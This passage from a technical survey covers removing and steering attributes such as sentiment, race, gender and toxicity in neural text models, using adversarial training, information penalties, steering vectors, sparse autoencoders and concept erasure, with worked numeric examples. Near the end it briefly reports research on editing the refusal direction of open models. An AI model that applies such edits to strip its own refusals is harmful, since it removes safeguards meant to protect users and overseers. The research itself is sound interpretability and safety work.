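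When Elazar and Goldberg trained a network only to predict sentiment, a classifier could still predict race from its codes with 64.5% accuracy, compared with 83.9% for a network trained directly to predict race. When they added a discriminator, its accuracy was 49.0%, but a new classifier with the same architecture reached 56.0% on the same tweets and 59.7% on 166,000 new ones. For the other combinations of task and attribute, new classifiers reached between 57.3% and 63.1%. The discriminator therefore removed some information about race, but much less than its own accuracy suggested.

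They then tried larger discriminators, higher weights and several discriminators at once. Five discriminators reduced the recovery of race from the sentiment codes to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn its main task. A weight of 5 left sentiment predictions at chance. No setting stopped the leak in every case, and no method was always the best. When race was correlated with sentiment in the training data, as it might be in real hiring records, a new classifier recovered race with 60.6% accuracy after standard adversarial training. Larger discriminators made this leak worse, but five smaller ones reduced the classifier's accuracy to 58.6%.

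### Why the discriminator fails while the information remains

The discriminator and the code change at the same time. Suppose the first number in z is +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, and the discriminator predicts "positive" whenever that number is above zero. Swapping the signs makes every prediction wrong and raises the discriminator's loss, so training pushes the encoder towards the swap. The discriminator then adjusts, the signs swap again, and its accuracy averages about 50%. When training stops, the signs stay fixed, so a new classifier can learn them and classify every review correctly. A real code has many numbers, which gives the encoder many more ways to move the information away from where the current discriminator detects it.

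A lagging discriminator may not be the whole explanation. Elazar and Goldberg tried restarting the discriminator at intervals, and training it alone for a while before letting it influence the encoder. Both should help a discriminator that lags behind, but neither improved the results. They also ruled out simple overfitting, in which the encoder hides the attribute only in its training examples. New classifiers trained on some of the encoder's training tweets recovered the attribute from the rest with 58.1% to 64.3% accuracy.

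Part of the leak came from rare words. Elazar and Goldberg trained ten encoders and ten new classifiers, and looked for tweets where at least nine of the ten classifiers predicted the same race for the author. These tweets used rarer words than tweets that split the classifiers evenly. This is likely because rare words appear too seldom during training for the discriminator to change how the encoder represents them. However, when they combined parts of a leaky encoder and a cleaner one, most of the leak came from the recurrent network that combines the words, and less from the vectors for single words.

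Information theory gives a more general reason. Colombo, Clavel and Piantanida (2021), in *A Novel Estimator of Mutual Information for Learning to Disentangle Textual Representations*, point out that a discriminator's loss gives only a lower bound on what the code contains:

I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) − L_adv.

For an evenly split attribute, H(Y) is one bit. A discriminator that always answers 50% also has a loss of one bit, so the inequality shows only that the code contains at least zero bits of information about the attribute. This is true of every code, even one that states the sentiment explicitly. Adversarial training reduces this lower bound, but not necessarily the actual amount of information.

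### Penalising the information itself

Colombo and colleagues replaced the adversarial loss with an estimated upper bound on the information. Let q(y|z) be a classifier's prediction from the code, and q̄(y) its average prediction over all codes. Their bound is

I(Z;Y) ≤ E[−log q̄(Y)] − E[−log q(Y|Z)] + D,

where D measures how far the classifier's predictions are from the true probabilities. If the classifier always answers 50%, the first two terms are one bit each and cancel out. All the remaining information then appears in D, so a code that merely defeats the classifier still incurs a penalty. In the sentiment example at λ = 10, D would be at least 0.395 bits.

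Colombo and colleagues cannot calculate D exactly, so they train another network to estimate it. They acknowledge that, with this estimate, the expression may no longer be a strict upper bound, but it still worked better than a discriminator in their experiments. On Elazar and Goldberg's tweets, it reduced a new classifier's accuracy at predicting race to chance, but also lowered accuracy on the main task by about 5%. A different type of classifier from the one they used might still predict race better than chance.

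Adversarial training also became unstable sooner. When Colombo and colleagues used it to change the sentiment of Yelp reviews, the text began to repeat itself at weights of 5 or more. With five restaurant categories instead of two sentiments, adversarial training broke down at a weight of only 0.01. An earlier information penalty, vCLUB-S, was stable but hard to adjust because it removed either very little of the attribute or nearly all the useful information. Even at its strongest, it produced the target sentiment in only about 40% of rewrites, compared with about 80% for the other methods.

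When the codes contained less information about sentiment, the model changed the sentiment more reliably, but its rewrites shared fewer word sequences with the originals and were less similar in meaning. The previous section's bounds predict this trade-off when sentiment and content are correlated. Estimating more accurately how much the codes reveal about sentiment makes it easier to choose a balance, but does not remove the trade-off.

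### Changing the output without separating the codes

Subramanian and colleagues drew a different conclusion from their test. If a model can change the sentiment of a review while its content code still reveals the original sentiment, then separation is not necessary for rewriting. They dropped the discriminator and used back-translation, a technique from machine translation, in four steps:

1. The current model rewrites a positive review x as a negative one, x̃.
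2. The encoder turns x̃ into a code.
3. The decoder receives this code with the label "positive".
4. Training adjusts the model to make the original review x more probable.

The code from step 2 comes from a negative text, but the correct output is positive. The decoder can get the sentiment right only by following the label, so it learns to follow the label even when the code carries the opposite sentiment. The output in step 4 is always a real review, which helps keep the writing fluent. A second loss trains the model to restore reviews from copies with missing and reordered words. Changing the relative weight of the two losses shifts the balance between changing the sentiment and keeping the content.

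On a set of Yelp sentences with human-written rewrites, the full system produced the target sentiment 80% of the time, with a BLEU score of 25.8. Without back-translation, these figures fell to 69% and 16.4. Adding a discriminator, which supplies an adversarial loss, did not help, giving 78% and 25.1. On full reviews of up to 100 words, the discriminator left the success rate almost unchanged, at 86% instead of 87%, but preserved less of the content, reducing overlap with the original from 54.5 to 45.5.

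BLEU can mislead here, because copying the input unchanged scored 30.6 on the same test sentences. Human ratings are better evidence. In 54.4% of comparisons, raters preferred the back-translation system to an earlier one that deleted and replaced sentiment phrases, and they preferred the earlier one in 20.8%. They found the intended sentiment in 69.7% of the back-translation system's rewrites and in 81.4% of those written by people.

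Another method edits the mixed code directly. Wang, Hua and Wan (2019), in *Controllable Unsupervised Text Attribute Transfer via Editing Entangled Latent Representation*, trained an autoencoder with no separation at all, and then a classifier that predicted sentiment from its codes. To rewrite a sentence, they repeatedly changed its code by

z* = z − w∇L(z, y′),

where L is the classifier's loss for the target sentiment y′ and the gradient ∇L shows which change in z would increase that loss fastest. Moving the opposite way makes the target sentiment more probable. The edits stop once the classifier's prediction is close enough to the target, and the decoder then writes a sentence from the new code. The method tries small values of w first, so that the code moves no further than necessary.

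A larger w makes a stronger edit. For "really good service and food.", w = 1 changed nothing, w = 3 gave "very good food but service is terrible!", and w = 5 gave "bad service and food!" On Yelp, 95.4% of the rewrites had the target sentiment by automatic evaluation, and their BLEU score was 24.6. Human raters gave them only 3.6 out of 5 for sentiment and 3.5 for keeping the content, so the automatic accuracy overstates how well the system worked for readers. Wang and colleagues also report that some edits picked up biases in the data unrelated to the attribute, or just added a phrase with the right sentiment.

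A model can control style without separating it from content, because only the output has to change. In Subramanian and colleagues' system, the style label overrides what the code contains. Wang and colleagues' system edits the code just enough to change what the decoder writes. Colombo and colleagues did find that separation made sentiment easier to change, but their model had no back-translation to teach the decoder to follow the label.

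Overriding the code is not enough when a later decision, such as how to rank complaints or job applicants, uses the code itself, or when a company shares codes on the understanding that they do not reveal personal details. Nothing corrects the leak afterwards in these cases, so the new-classifier test is essential.

### Separating toxic from harmless text

By 2022 researchers were adding such latent spaces to pretrained language models. Kwak, Kim and Hwang (2022), in *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space*, built ADLM on the small version of GPT-2. They used a discriminator to make toxicity easy to predict from the code, the opposite of how Fu and colleagues used theirs. Toxic and harmless text therefore ended up in different regions of the latent space, which makes toxicity easier to control but does not erase it from the representation.

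ADLM keeps the original GPT-2 layers fixed and adds one new layer, which receives GPT-2's representations together with a label, "toxic" or "non-toxic". The training loss has three parts. The first rewards accurate prediction of the next word given the label, the second rewards the discriminator for identifying the label from the new layer's output, and the third discourages large changes to the parameters that matter most for fluent text.

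ADLM scores every candidate for the next word twice, once under the label "toxic" and once under "non-toxic". If a candidate scores higher under "toxic", the method subtracts α times the difference from its non-toxic score. Otherwise, the candidate keeps its non-toxic score. Suppose "idiots" scores 2 under "non-toxic" and 5 under "toxic". With α = 1, its final score is 2 − 3 = −1, which makes the word much less likely.

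Kwak and colleagues tested the system on 10,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, using the standard procedure and Perspective API.

| Model | Mean worst toxicity, toxic openings | Mean worst toxicity, harmless openings | Share of harmless openings with a toxic continuation | Seconds per 100 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 48% | 3.56 |
| GeDi | 0.31 | 0.37 | 23% | 10.45 |
| DExperts | 0.42 | 0.28 | 8% | 23.99 |
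| ADLM | 0.28 | 0.22 | 4% | 5.45 |

GeDi and DExperts use additional language models to change the word scores, which makes them slower. ADLM has only 7 million more parameters than GPT-2, which has 124 million. The discriminator reduced toxicity, but balancing the training data helped more. Before balancing, the data contained about nine times as much harmless text as toxic text. On harmless openings, the mean worst toxicity rose from 0.22 to 0.31 without the discriminator and to 0.43 without the balancing.

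Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, also rose, from 59 for GPT-2 to 160 for ADLM, compared with 96 for DExperts and 201 for GeDi. Kwak and colleagues attribute much of the increase to incoherent continuations that avoid toxicity after toxic openings. ADLM continued the opening "Every Monday we publish the most unbelievable stories" with a passage about electronic technologies and public education. Even so, the 45 people who rated the outputs found ADLM's less toxic and more fluent than those of GeDi and DExperts, and about as coherent.

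The toxicity scores also have a weakness. Jigsaw, which runs Perspective, produced the labelled comments used to train ADLM, so the training data and the test may share errors. For example, Kwak and colleagues noticed that Perspective often gave high flirtation scores to harmless sentences with words such as "she" and "women".

In conversation, ADLM reduced the share of offensive replies from 64.2% to 6.8% when added to DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 for dialogue. The share of replies that took no position on the previous message rose from 38.2% to 60.4%. This may be an improvement when the message is abusive, since agreement would be worse. But the share of replies that disagreed also fell, from 11.6% to 0.8%, so ADLM changed the positions the chatbot took as well as its tone.

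*Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space* (2022) describes another way to control a fixed language model. An encoder turns sentences into codes that the language model can use as a prompt. A reversible function then maps the irregularly distributed codes for each attribute onto a simple bell curve. To generate positive text, the method draws a point from the "positive" curve, maps it back to a code and prompts the language model with it. At its strongest setting, the method produced the requested sentiment 99.7% of the time. On detoxification it scored 95.7%, slightly below the 96.9% of Mix&Match, the best competing method.

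### Separate codes in 2026

Research on separate latent codes continues, but on small models and often with different attributes. In the doctoral thesis *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models*, Zhang (2026) builds autoencoders around models such as T5 and Qwen2.5-0.5B to separate sentence structure from meaning and to control parts of a sentence, such as who acts and what the action is. In one experiment on mathematical derivations, feeding structure and meaning to the decoder separately improved the results. Such work may help explain how a code organises a sentence, but the attributes it separates are far from toxicity or demographic bias.

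For everyday rewriting, prompting a strong model has very probably replaced these systems. A user can ask a current assistant to remove the insult from the customer's message and keep every fact, without labelled data or further training. This is a judgement about practice. Subramanian and colleagues and Wang and colleagues compared their systems only with other specially trained ones. A direct comparison would have both approaches rewrite the same messages and have people check each result for lost or invented facts.

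Prompting does not solve leakage, however, because the model still represents the insult while it writes the polite version. Retraining a large model with a separate content code would be expensive, so researchers who need to remove the attribute from the representation usually have to find where the pretrained model already encodes it.

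## Finding an attribute's subspace in a pretrained model

Most methods for finding an attribute in a pretrained model rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent features as directions in their activations. The strong form of the hypothesis covers all features, and the weak form only some. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collected the evidence on both in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Researchers have found directions for the sentiment of film reviews in GPT-2 small and for gender in Llama 2 7B, and have made models such as GPT-J less toxic by adding a vector. But the strong form is false, because GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and GPT-J arranges numbers in a spiral.

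The weak form is almost impossible to refute, since its defenders can always reply that the counterexample was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to name the model, layer, feature and dataset whenever they claim linearity. Results also depend heavily on how researchers define the feature. In a small network trained on moves in the board game Othello, linear probes distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62% to 75% accuracy. When the labels were "my stone" and "your stone" instead, accuracy reached 99%. A failed search for a toxicity direction may likewise mean that the labels do not match the property the model encodes.

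### More features than dimensions

A language model probably represents many more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, analyse it by giving each feature two vectors. They write a representation as

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …,

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and aᵢ is its representation vector, the direction in which h moves as the feature gets stronger. A probe vector bᵢ measures the feature through the dot product bᵢ·h. The measurement is accurate if bᵢ·aᵢ = 1 and bᵢ is nearly at right angles to every other feature's representation vector.

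The best direction for detecting an attribute can be a bad one for changing it. Suppose the representation vector is (1, 0) for insults and (0.6, 0.8) for informality. These vectors are not at right angles, but the probe vectors (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) still measure both features exactly. A message with an insult strength of 3 and an informality of 2 is at (4.2, 1.6). Subtracting 3 × (1, 0) moves it to (1.2, 1.6), where the insult strength is 0 and the informality is still 2. Moving the original message along the insult's probe vector until the insult strength is 0 takes it to (2.28, 3.04) instead, which raises the informality to 3.8.

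If a third feature has its own arrow in the same plane, the insult probe would have to be at right angles to two arrows that point in different directions, which is impossible in two dimensions. Some interference is therefore unavoidable, but it stays small if few features are active at once. Garg and colleagues proved that if no text has more than k active features, about k² log m dimensions are enough for linear probes to measure m features with small error, and nearly that many are necessary. A model can therefore store a huge number of features, but doubling the number active at once roughly quadruples the dimensions it needs. Nonlinear methods need only about k log(m/k) dimensions, so a nonlinear probe may recover an attribute that linear probes cannot measure accurately.

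### Extracting the directions

The simplest method subtracts one average from another:

s = μ₊ − μ₋,

where μ₊ is the mean representation of the examples with the attribute and μ₋ the mean of those without it. As *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains, Activation Addition uses a single pair of prompts, while Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs. Averaging makes the result depend less on the peculiarities of any one pair.

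Another option is to train a linear probe and use its weights as the direction. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a classical relative of the probe, uses the direction Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where Σ describes how the examples vary within each group. Multiplying the mean difference μ₊ − μ₋ by Σ⁻¹ turns it away from directions in which the examples vary a lot, which helps classification. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the probe direction a filter, because it is good for reading a concept, and the mean difference a pattern, because it is how the representations actually move. The mean difference captures this movement only if everything else in the examples varies independently of the attribute.

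The evidence mostly favours the mean difference for editing. On Waterbirds, an image dataset, results improved steadily as researchers moved from the filter to the pattern. In language models, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) found that mean-difference directions affected the output significantly more than directions from logistic regression or LDA.

An attribute may need more than one direction. Suppose insults move the representation by (4, 0) and threats by (0, 4), and the examples contain equal numbers of each. The mean difference is (2, 2), and projecting it out of the insult's (4, 0) leaves (2, −2), which has half the original squared length. Singular value decomposition (SVD) can find the subspace that contains both directions. The researcher puts the difference between the two members of each pair in a row of a matrix D and factorises it as D = UΣVᵀ,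 where Σ now holds the singular values. The first k columns of V span the k-dimensional subspace that accounts for the most squared length in the differences. The sign of each column is arbitrary, so anyone steering with one must check which way reduces toxicity.

Sparse autoencoders look for many features at once, without labelled pairs. In the standard form given by *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), the autoencoder turns h into a much longer list z and then rebuilds it:

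z = σ(hW_enc + b_enc), ĥ = zW_dec + b_dec, loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + β‖z‖₁.

Here σ is an activation function. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error, and the second keeps most entries of z at or near zero. Each row of W_dec is a candidate direction. Ideally, insults and informality get separate rows even though their directions overlap. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives conditions under which the true features can be recovered. If the texts cover the combinations of features richly enough, any efficient alternative set needs at least twice as many features as the true set to describe some texts. But if every insulting text in the data is also informal, the data lack some of those combinations.

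The researcher still has to choose a feature from the list, and the obvious scores can mislead. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared one such score with the effect of steering along each feature. The score was typically 130 to 400 times larger than the effect and had the wrong sign in 21% to 50% of cases. Studies also disagree on whether these features steer better than simpler directions. *AxBench* (2025) tested 500 concepts on Gemma 2 models and found that simple baselines did better. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) used the same benchmark's ratings on Gemma 2 9B and found that sparse autoencoders can outperform those baselines.

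### Choosing the layer, the token and the number of directions

Middle layers usually work best. Lee and colleagues report that probing and steering for sentiment and toxicity are most effective there, and that in one 28-layer model the 15th layer was best for six behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy. There is no settled explanation for this, since the theory behind linear directions mostly concerns the last layer.

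Probe accuracy is a poor way to choose between layers. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), a probe fitted 26 magnitudes perfectly at every layer, but this was almost guaranteed because each input vector had 4,096 dimensions. The researchers instead changed the representation at several layers, measured the effect on the output, and compared it with the effect of ten random directions.

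Most methods read the representation at the last token, because the model has processed the whole text only at that point. The choice of token affects the result. Braun found that vectors from prompts ending with an answer letter often pointed in quite different directions from vectors from prompts ending just before it. In the customer's message, the last token may be the full stop after a polite closing line, while averaging over all tokens would dilute a two-word insult. A sensible default is to extract the vector at the same kind of position where the edit will apply.

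The singular values give a starting point for choosing how many directions to include in the subspace, because a sharp drop after the second suggests that two are enough. Including more directions removes more of the attribute but also more of everything else. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) face the reverse choice in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, where they remove content to isolate an author's style. A researcher can choose the number by adding directions until the attribute stops getting weaker on held-out pairs. Both members of a pair must stay on the same side of the split, and the test should be repeated with shuffled labels, as in *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), to show what score chance alone would give.

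### When the toxic examples are also informal

All these methods depend on which examples are used. Suppose each message has an insult coordinate, which is 4 for insulting messages and 0 for harmless ones, and an informality coordinate, which is 5 for informal messages and 0 for formal ones. A researcher collects ten insulting messages, eight of them informal, and ten harmless messages, two of them informal.

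| | Mean insult | Mean informality |
|---|---|---|
| Insulting messages | 4 | 4 |
| Harmless messages | 0 | 1 |
| Difference | 4 | 3 |

The mean difference is (4, 3), which gives the direction (0.8, 0.6). Along this direction, a friendly informal message at (0, 5) measures 3.0 and a formal insult at (4, 0) measures 3.2, so the two look almost equally toxic. Subtracting (4, 3) from the formal insult moves it to (0, −3), which is more formal than any message in the collection.

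Matched pairs solve this problem. For each insulting message, someone writes a harmless version in the same register, so (4, 5) is paired with (0, 5) and (4, 0) with (0, 0). Every difference is then (4, 0), and so is the mean difference. If deleting the insult would also shorten the message, the writer can replace "You idiots" with a neutral greeting of similar length.

The confound disappears because both groups have the same mix of informal and formal messages, not because the messages are paired. The mean of the paired differences always equals the difference of the group means, so unpaired groups with five informal and five formal messages each would also give (4, 0). Pairing is still useful because it holds constant properties that nobody thought to label and lets us check the individual differences against each other.

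SVD does not correct for badly matched pairs. Suppose the researcher pairs the original twenty messages so that six pairs match an informal insult with a formal harmless message and the other four pairs agree in register. The top singular vector is then (0.72, 0.69), which is even closer to the informality direction than the mean difference was.

The same problem occurs in real data. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studied models that classified whether one statement contradicted another. On contradictions, nearly all correct answers were "contradiction" and nearly all mistakes were "entailment", so a vector meant to capture better reasoning mainly captured a preference for one label. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) warns that mean differences can also encode topic, writing style and length.

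*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) used pairs that differ in a single word, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". This excludes most confounds, but the vector may represent those two words better than it represents mood in longer texts. For toxicity, the insult, topic and sentence structure should therefore vary across pairs.

### Signs that a vector will be unreliable

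Even with well-matched examples, the vector may work on some inputs and fail on others. In Braun's experiments with Llama 2 7B Chat, steering moved about a third of the test answers in the wrong direction. The share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset.

The reliability of steering was partly predictable from the training pairs. Steering was more reliable when the pairs' individual differences pointed in similar directions, which Braun measured by their cosine with the steering vector. A cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel, so their mean is short. The average length of a single difference was about twice that of the mean for the most steerable datasets, and more than four times for the least steerable.

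Braun measured the other predictor, the separation along the steering direction mentioned earlier, as

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((v₊ + v₋)/2),

where m₊ and m₋ are the two groups' means along the direction and v₊ and v₋ their variances. With means of 1 and −1, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a d′ of 4, and a standard deviation of 2 gives a d′ of 1, which means a large overlap. Braun also found that LDA could fully separate the groups in a dataset that was hard to steer. This says little about how the model encodes the behaviour, because Braun fitted and tested LDA on the same 1,000 examples, each a vector of 4,096 numbers. In that many dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate 1,000 points, even with random labels.

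More data would not have helped much, since for most datasets a vector from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from 500 pairs. Braun tried seven kinds of training prompt, and none was clearly better than the others. These results come from multiple-choice questions on one model, so the predictors may be weaker for open-ended text.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) corrupted the training pairs for six behaviours on Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. Steering still mostly worked with up to 10% to 20% of the pairs corrupted. Swapped labels mainly shorten the vector. If a share p of typical pairs has the wrong labels, the mean shrinks from s to (1 − 2p)s, so 20% wrong labels leave 60% of the length, and a larger steering strength can compensate.

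Pairs that consistently show another behaviour are more harmful because they change the vector's direction. If the correct vector is (4, 0) and 30% of the pairs have the difference (0, 4), the result is (2.8, 1.2), and steering with it also promotes the other behaviour. Anderson and colleagues reduced most such effects with a robust estimate of the mean that gives less weight to distant points, but this was less reliable when the two behaviours had similar vectors. It is also unlikely to help with the informality problem, because most of the examples there are misleading and so aren't outliers.

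Another remedy is to keep only the part of the vector that affects relevant words. *Locus* (Tallini, Basile et al., 2026) starts from the unembedding matrix, which turns the model's final representation into a score for each possible next token. The column for "idiot", for example, is the direction that raises that word's score. The method, LocUS, takes the columns for a list of attribute words and selects the attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) whose output those columns reconstruct best. It then restricts the mean difference in those heads to directions linked to the listed words.

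LocUS had a stronger effect than the plain mean difference in eight of nine combinations of model and task. On Mistral 7B, the toxicity rate fell from 0.237 to 0.060 with the mean difference and to 0.020 with LocUS, while accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed at about 62%. The stronger effect usually came with less fluent text. On Llama 8B, perplexity in the toxicity test rose from 9.4 to 11.2 with the mean difference and to 14.3 with LocUS.

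Restricting the vector to certain words may not remove the confound. Tallini and colleagues derived their word lists automatically from the contrast data, so "gonna" could end up on the list if insulting messages contain it more often. A person can remove such words, but MMLU and perplexity would not show whether the edit changed the register. The method also works only for attributes that show up in particular words, which excludes much sarcasm and many threats.

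### Whether the vector is the attribute

Even a vector that steers reliably may be one of many that would. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue this using the Jacobian J, a matrix that gives the change in each output score for a small change in each number of the representation. If o(h) is the list of output scores, then for small α

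o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv.

The null space of J contains every vector v₀ with Jv₀ = 0. Since J(v + v₀) = Jv, adding v₀ to a steering vector v does not change its effect. For example, if the output depends only on the first coordinate, (2, 0) and (2, 7) have the same effect. The output alone therefore cannot determine which vector represents the attribute.

The algebra is correct, but it requires a null space that contains more than the zero vector. J has a row for every token in the vocabulary and far fewer columns, so its null space may contain only the zero vector. J also changes with the prompt, and v₀ would have to be in the null space for every prompt. As evidence that such a v₀ exists, Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how many directions the representations of 200 prompts varied in, and found 57 to 63 in Llama 3.1 8B, out of 4,096 dimensions. But 200 points can vary in at most 199 directions,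 so at least 95% of the dimensions would have looked unused in any case. Moving the representation along a direction in which prompts do not vary may still strongly affect the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that these directions match the null space of J.

They then tested vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. They compared trait scores from steering with each vector v alone and with v plus a random vector at right angles to it. The average difference was 0.12 standard deviations on Llama and 0.13 on Qwen, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. However, the random vectors had length one, so if v was much longer, adding them barely changed it. In a later test, the difference reached about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath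 attribute this to noisier classifiers, but more noise would increase the standard deviation and so make the measured difference smaller.

A more serious problem is that two vectors also give similar scores if neither has much effect. The paper shows unsteered trait scores only as the zero point of a plot, and gives no effect size for steering compared with no steering. In the most striking result, two sentiment vectors for Llama had a cosine of −0.54, but the resulting scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. One vector came from the mean difference and the other from principal component analysis, a method related to SVD.

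If both vectors have length one and the first is v, the second is −0.54v + 0.84w, where w is a unit vector at right angles to v. In the linear approximation, the −0.54v part pushes sentiment the wrong way, so w would need about 1.8 times the effect of v for the second vector to match the first. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that both vectors barely changed the sentiment. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so the same analysis could have returned the opposite vector, with a cosine of +0.54.

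The paper's measurements of the output scores point to the same conclusion. The table shows how much steering with v changed the next-token scores, and how much they changed again when Venkatesh and Kurapath added a vector of the same length at right angles to v.

| Trait | Qwen: v | Qwen: added vector | Llama: v | Llama: added vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 119.1 | 64.4 |
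| Sentiment | 67.6 | 62.8 | 87.7 | 61.8 |
| Truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 206.0 | 121.3 |
| Politeness | 53.1 | 53.0 | 116.9 | 98.7 |
| Agreeableness | 75.7 | 64.6 | 120.0 | 85.0 |

On Qwen, the added vector changed the output about as much as v did, so it was clearly not in the null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that adding it changed the scores less than replacing v with a random vector, but replacing v changes the representation by about √2 times as much. If all directions had similar effects, the effect of adding a vector would be 1/√2, or 0.71, times the effect of replacing v. On Qwen, this ratio was between 0.67 and 0.73. On Llama, v had a larger effect than the added vectors.

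Braun provides better evidence that several vectors can work, because it compared steering with no steering. The vectors from the seven kinds of prompt had pairwise cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, and all of them shifted the average answer in the intended direction. On individual questions, though, some vectors tended to work where others failed.

To show that a steering vector works, a researcher needs to compare it on new inputs with no steering and with random vectors of the same length. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), for example, a probe could detect when a model was carrying an error forward in its reasoning, but steering along the probe's direction changed the error rate no more than steering along a random one.

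Showing that the vector represents toxicity itself, rather than a correlated trait such as informality, requires further evidence. Vectors from datasets with different confounds should point in similar directions, and moving activations along them should change toxicity without changing informality. Even if both hold, the model may also encode toxicity in directions that hardly affect its output, which steering tests would not detect.

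## Changing or removing the attribute once its subspace is known

Even with a reliable direction, we must still choose how to edit along it, and that choice affects how much of the attribute and the content survives. Suppose a hiring model encodes each CV as two numbers. Gender moves a CV along **f** = (1, 0), so women's CVs average (3, 0) and men's average (−1, 0). Experience moves it along **u** = (0.6, 0.8). The two groups are the same size, and experience is equally common in both. Five extra units of experience add (3, 4), which puts an experienced woman at (6, 4) and an equally experienced man at (2, 4).

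The table shows what six edits do to these four CVs. All six edits need labelled examples beforehand, but only one needs the applicant's gender as an input when the model runs.

| Edit | Average woman | Average man | Experienced woman | Experienced man | Reversible? | Label needed at run time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 0) | (−1, 0) | (6, 4) | (2, 4) | – | – |
| Add −4**f** to every CV | (−1, 0) | (−5, 0) | (2, 4) | (−2, 4) | Yes | No |
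| Add −4**f** to women's CVs only | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (2, 4) | (2, 4) | Only with the labels | Yes |
| Orthogonal projection | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | No | No |
| Midpoint shift | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 4) | (1, 4) | No | No |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No | No |
| LEACE | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | No | No |

### Adding a vector

Vector addition computes h′ = h + αr, where r is usually the difference between the group means, here (4, 0), and α sets the strength. With α = −1, every CV moves four units to the left. The women's mean is now where the men's was, but the men's has moved too, so the gap is still 4. Anyone who knows the vector can add it back, and a classifier can still separate the groups by shifting its threshold. Addition can push a model's output in one direction, but it removes no information from the representation.

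Moving only the women's CVs is enough to close the gap. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) considered affine edits, which multiply a vector by a matrix and add a constant. They proved that adding the mean difference is the smallest such edit, in mean squared distance, that changes one group and gives both groups the same mean. Applying the edit requires knowing each input's group, so they trained a small network to predict gender from the representation, with 96.8% accuracy. If the network mistakes the average man for a woman, the edit moves his CV from −1 to −5, away from the mean the two groups should share.

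Singh and colleagues also derived an edit that matches the groups' covariances as well as their means, giving both groups the same spread. They tested this edit and the means-only edit on the occupation task from *Bias in Bios*, using GPT-2 representations. Matching only the means reduced the typical difference between the shares of men and women classified correctly from 0.168 to 0.094, and accuracy fell from 67.6% to 67.0%. Matching the covariances too reduced the difference to 0.070, with accuracy at 66.0%.

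### Zero is not a neutral value

Orthogonal projection removes the whole component along the attribute direction:

h′ = h − (**f**·h)**f**.

Zeroing the gender coordinate puts both groups at 0, which is closer to the men's average of −1 than to the women's average of 3. Later layers, which were trained on unedited representations, may therefore treat every applicant as slightly male. The harm can be much greater when both groups are far from the origin. If the averages were 43 and 39, the gap would still be 4, but zeroing would move a typical CV by about 41 units, far outside the range the later layers were trained on.

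A midpoint shift sets the coordinate to the neutral value b instead:

h′ = h − (**f**·h − b)**f**, where b = (3 + (−1))/2 = 1.

The result differs from orthogonal projection only by the constant vector b**f**. A linear classifier trained afterwards can do equally well on either, because its constant term can offset the difference. The choice of b matters when the rest of the model stays frozen, as it usually does with a large language model.

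Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, put these operations into one formula, which they call affine concept editing:

h′ = h − proj(h) + proj(μ₋) + αr.

Here proj(h) is the part of h along r, and μ₋ is the mean of the examples without the attribute. In the hiring example, with the men's mean as μ₋, α = 0 sets the gender coordinate to −1, α = 1 sets it to 3, and α = ½ gives the midpoint. Vector addition and orthogonal projection each use only some of these terms.

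Marshall and colleagues tested affine editing on one behaviour, declining requests, in ten open models. On Llama 3 8B, a given α produced more consistent behaviour across prompts with affine editing than with vector addition. On a recurrent model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, orthogonal projection produced strings of stray numbers and symbols, while affine editing produced coherent text.

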